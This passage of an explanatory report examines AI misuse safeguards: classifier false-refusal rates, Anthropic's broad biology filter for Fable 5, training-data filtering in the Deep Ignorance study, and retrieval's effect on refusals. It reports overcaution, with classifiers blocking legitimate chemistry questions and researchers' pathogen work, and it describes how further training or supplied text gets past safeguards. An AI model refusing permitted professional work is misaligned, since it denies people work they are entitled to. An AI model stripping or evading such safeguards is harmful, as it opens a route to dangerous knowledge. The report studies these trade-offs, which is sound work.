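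A developer can fill a gap by adding to the list, but each addition causes more false refusals. The later chemical weapons filter refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. If a developer built ten such filters for different specialist fields, each with the same error rate, and their mistakes never overlapped, together they would block 3.8% of harmless conversations, or about 1 in 26.

Even if a filter wrongly blocks only 0.38% of harmless conversations, most of its blocks are mistakes, because so few people ask about chemical weapons. If 10 in every million conversations were hazardous and the filter caught them all, it would also block about 3,800 harmless ones, so only about 1 block in 380 would be correct. The 10 is hypothetical, but any realistic figure leads to the same conclusion. A company would therefore need a second check before banning or reporting everyone the filter blocked.

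### The cost to legitimate work

One drawback is the extra computing, since the later classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Nearly all the text they processed was user input, because an average conversation had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens.

It is harder to avoid blocking scientists' harmless questions. On chemistry-related conversations from real users, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On harmless exam questions, the classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test. So the classifiers made the most mistakes on the questions that a professional chemist would be most likely to ask. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that the smaller ones couldn't interpret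 the chemistry well enough.

By 2026, Anthropic was making this trade-off with a far more capable model, Claude Fable 5, which it launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's tests showed the model could give a malicious user significant help, and that without such a broad filter the company would have had to delay the release by weeks or months.

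The system passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. A user whose request is blocked by mistake therefore still gets an answer, so blocking becomes the better choice at a lower probability of harm. In the first section's example, the penalty for a forbidden answer was nine times that for a needless refusal, and the threshold for blocking was 10%. If the substitute answer reduces the penalty for a needless refusal from 1 point to 0.3, the threshold falls to about 3%, so a developer with a good substitute can justify blocking much more.

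In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology filter to describe permitted uses in more detail, with advice from inside and outside experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new filter passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now usually get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic says the filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't give an attack success rate.

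It does explain why the company didn't simply permit legitimate research. People with bad intentions can describe their work as ordinary research, and ordinary research can involve dangerous material. The blood pressure drug captopril, for example, came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a researcher who asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal for making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Anthropic blocked the request. Similar research can contribute to vaccines and treatments, so it is hard to tell from a request like this whether the filter stopped an attacker or a legitimate virologist.

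Other scientists have run into the same barriers. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The article's main text covers this in one sentence, without a source. It doesn't describe the requests or identify the model, so the block could have come from a classifier or from refusal training. In *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a researcher asks whether safeguards that hinder work on preventing disease could consider good intentions.

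Although a model can't verify a user's intentions, a company can check the user's identity. Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. One practical advantage of a separate filter is that the company can relax it for an approved laboratory without retraining the main model or loosening the rules for the public. But such a program helps in an outbreak only if the researchers already have approval or can get it very quickly.

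### Training a model without biothreat text

A filter on the developer's servers doesn't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Modest further training can also erase the model's refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested keeping hazardous material out of the training data, a safeguard meant to work without a filter and after further training.

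They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion fragments of text. To avoid working with real weapons information, they used as a stand-in the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test described earlier. The test's creators had also assembled 24,453 scientific documents on related subjects. A language model extracted a list of technical terms from these documents, and a simple program searched the training data for those terms.

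The program kept documents with fewer than two listed terms, which made up more than 90% of the total. The strict filter removed the rest. A weaker filter also removed them for most of the training, but in the final phase it sent them to a small classifier, which could approve them. Searching for words takes little computation, so the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

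The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On the WMDP biology questions, they scored no better than chance when the test didn't show the answer options. They did somewhat better than chance in multiple choice, perhaps because models learn tricks for that format. This is another reason to distrust multiple-choice scores as a measure of hazardous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breakers, the method from the IBM experiments that scrambles a model's internal signals on unwanted subjects. Before anyone tampered with the models, the two methods worked about equally well, though circuit breakers did better on multiple-choice questions and filtering did better on questions without answer options.

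The models differed when the researchers trained them further, on up to 300 million fragments of biothreat-related text over 10,000 steps, to see whether the knowledge would come back. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as the safeguards added after training. In earlier studies, added safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. Circuit breakers wore off quickly even when the new training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. A business that adapted a model protected by circuit breakers for a harmless purpose could therefore remove the protection by accident.

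The test of the filtered models was still limited, since 300 million fragments is only about 0.05% of their original training data. The researchers point out that anyone able to run 10,000 training steps could easily run more. They think good training material would be harder to get, since making the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 and a truly dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. Most individuals could not afford that, but a government could.

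The models were also small and were not trained as chatbots, so the experiments measured knowledge rather than refusals. A much larger model might work out some of the removed facts from the science left in its training data, but nobody knows how many. The study is therefore better evidence about models the size of the smaller Apertus, whose developers also relied on its limited capability, than about a commercial model that outscores virologists.

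Filtering also seems to keep knowledge out of a model without making the model less prone to bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to lead into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that abuse takes no special knowledge, while a scientific procedure depends on exact facts from a small share of documents. If they are right, filtering would do little against the attack planning in GAO's tests, because choosing a building and a date takes little specialist knowledge.

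### When someone supplies the text

A model trained on data with dangerous information filtered out can still use that information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of scientific papers, and the models did well when the relevant summary came with the question. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

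Cleaning the training data has a serious limit because many chatbots now search the web. They usually do this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The knowledge then comes from the documents, and the model only has to understand and organise them. Cleaned training data would therefore protect less well the easier the information is to find with a search engine.

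Retrieved documents also affect refusals, sometimes even when they are unrelated to the question. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) sorts models' responses by whether they were safe and by the reason for any refusal. In one example, the small model Phi received a question about causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, it declined to assist and suggested contacting the authorities, but with a random set of documents about gardening, it declined because the documents didn't mention the subject.

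Both replies count as refusals, but the second is much less reassuring because a chatbot that refuses for lack of information may answer once its search finds something relevant. One example can't show how often that happens, but it shows why tests of search-based chatbots should record the reason for each refusal.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* assigned these labels with a language model, which agreed with human annotators 85% of the time. Many responses were neither harmful nor refusals. They often acknowledged that the question was harmful and explained how to proceed safely, which is close to what OpenAI wants from a safe completion.

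Retrieval can also cause false refusals. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models that decline a harmless question because the retrieved text contains harmful material. A toxicologist's searches are likely to return such material often, so even a chatbot that correctly recognizes harmless questions could be frustrating for them to use.

An output classifier has an advantage here because it checks the answer itself, wherever the information came from. It could catch a hazardous procedure that the model copied from a website, if the subject was on the classifier's list. But Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions and did not establish how well their classifiers would work in other settings.

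### Recognising what to block or remove

Both approaches need someone to identify the hazardous material first. Anthropic could build on an international treaty for chemical weapons, and O'Brien's team had a ready-made set of biology documents. For missile guidance or military radar, a developer could start from the US Munitions List. But the list mainly names equipment, so experts would still have to work out which information is hazardous and write rules or collect documents to match.

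Filtering training data may be especially difficult for subjects like weapons guidance. O'Brien's team expects filtering to work when the knowledge comes from a small share of documents, but guidance software draws on control theory and navigation mathematics, which appear throughout ordinary engineering. Removing all of that material would make a model worse at designing aircraft and survey drones, while leaving it in would give the model most of the foundations for guidance software. Checking finished answers with a classifier is more manageable, since the classifier can allow the general mathematics and block its application to a weapon.

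Technical vocabulary causes mistakes in both methods. In the final phase of training, the strict word-list filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 9.4% of documents, while the version that added a classifier removed 5.0%. The classifier evidently cleared nearly half of what the word list caught. Anthropic's filter made the same kind of mistake on hard chemistry questions.

Mistakes are much easier to correct in a separate filter than in training data. Users complain about false refusals, and Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5 within about two months of its launch. If a hazardous document gets into the training data, the developer has to retrain the model or try to make it unlearn the material, which rarely works completely. If the developer removes too much, nobody may notice until a scientist gets a poor answer. A verification scheme can't give that scientist knowledge the model doesn't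 have, although the scientist can supply the relevant papers.

Combining safeguards helps less if they all miss the same subjects. Suppose that a model answers 20% of hazardous questions and a classifier misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, only

$$0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.01$$

or 1% of the questions get a hazardous answer. But suppose that 3% of the questions come from a specialist field that neither the refusal training nor the classifier's list covers. The classifier's 5% can include all of these, and the model may answer them all, so at least 3% get through. Adding a third safeguard based on the same list wouldn't lower that figure, whereas one expert who knew the missing field might.
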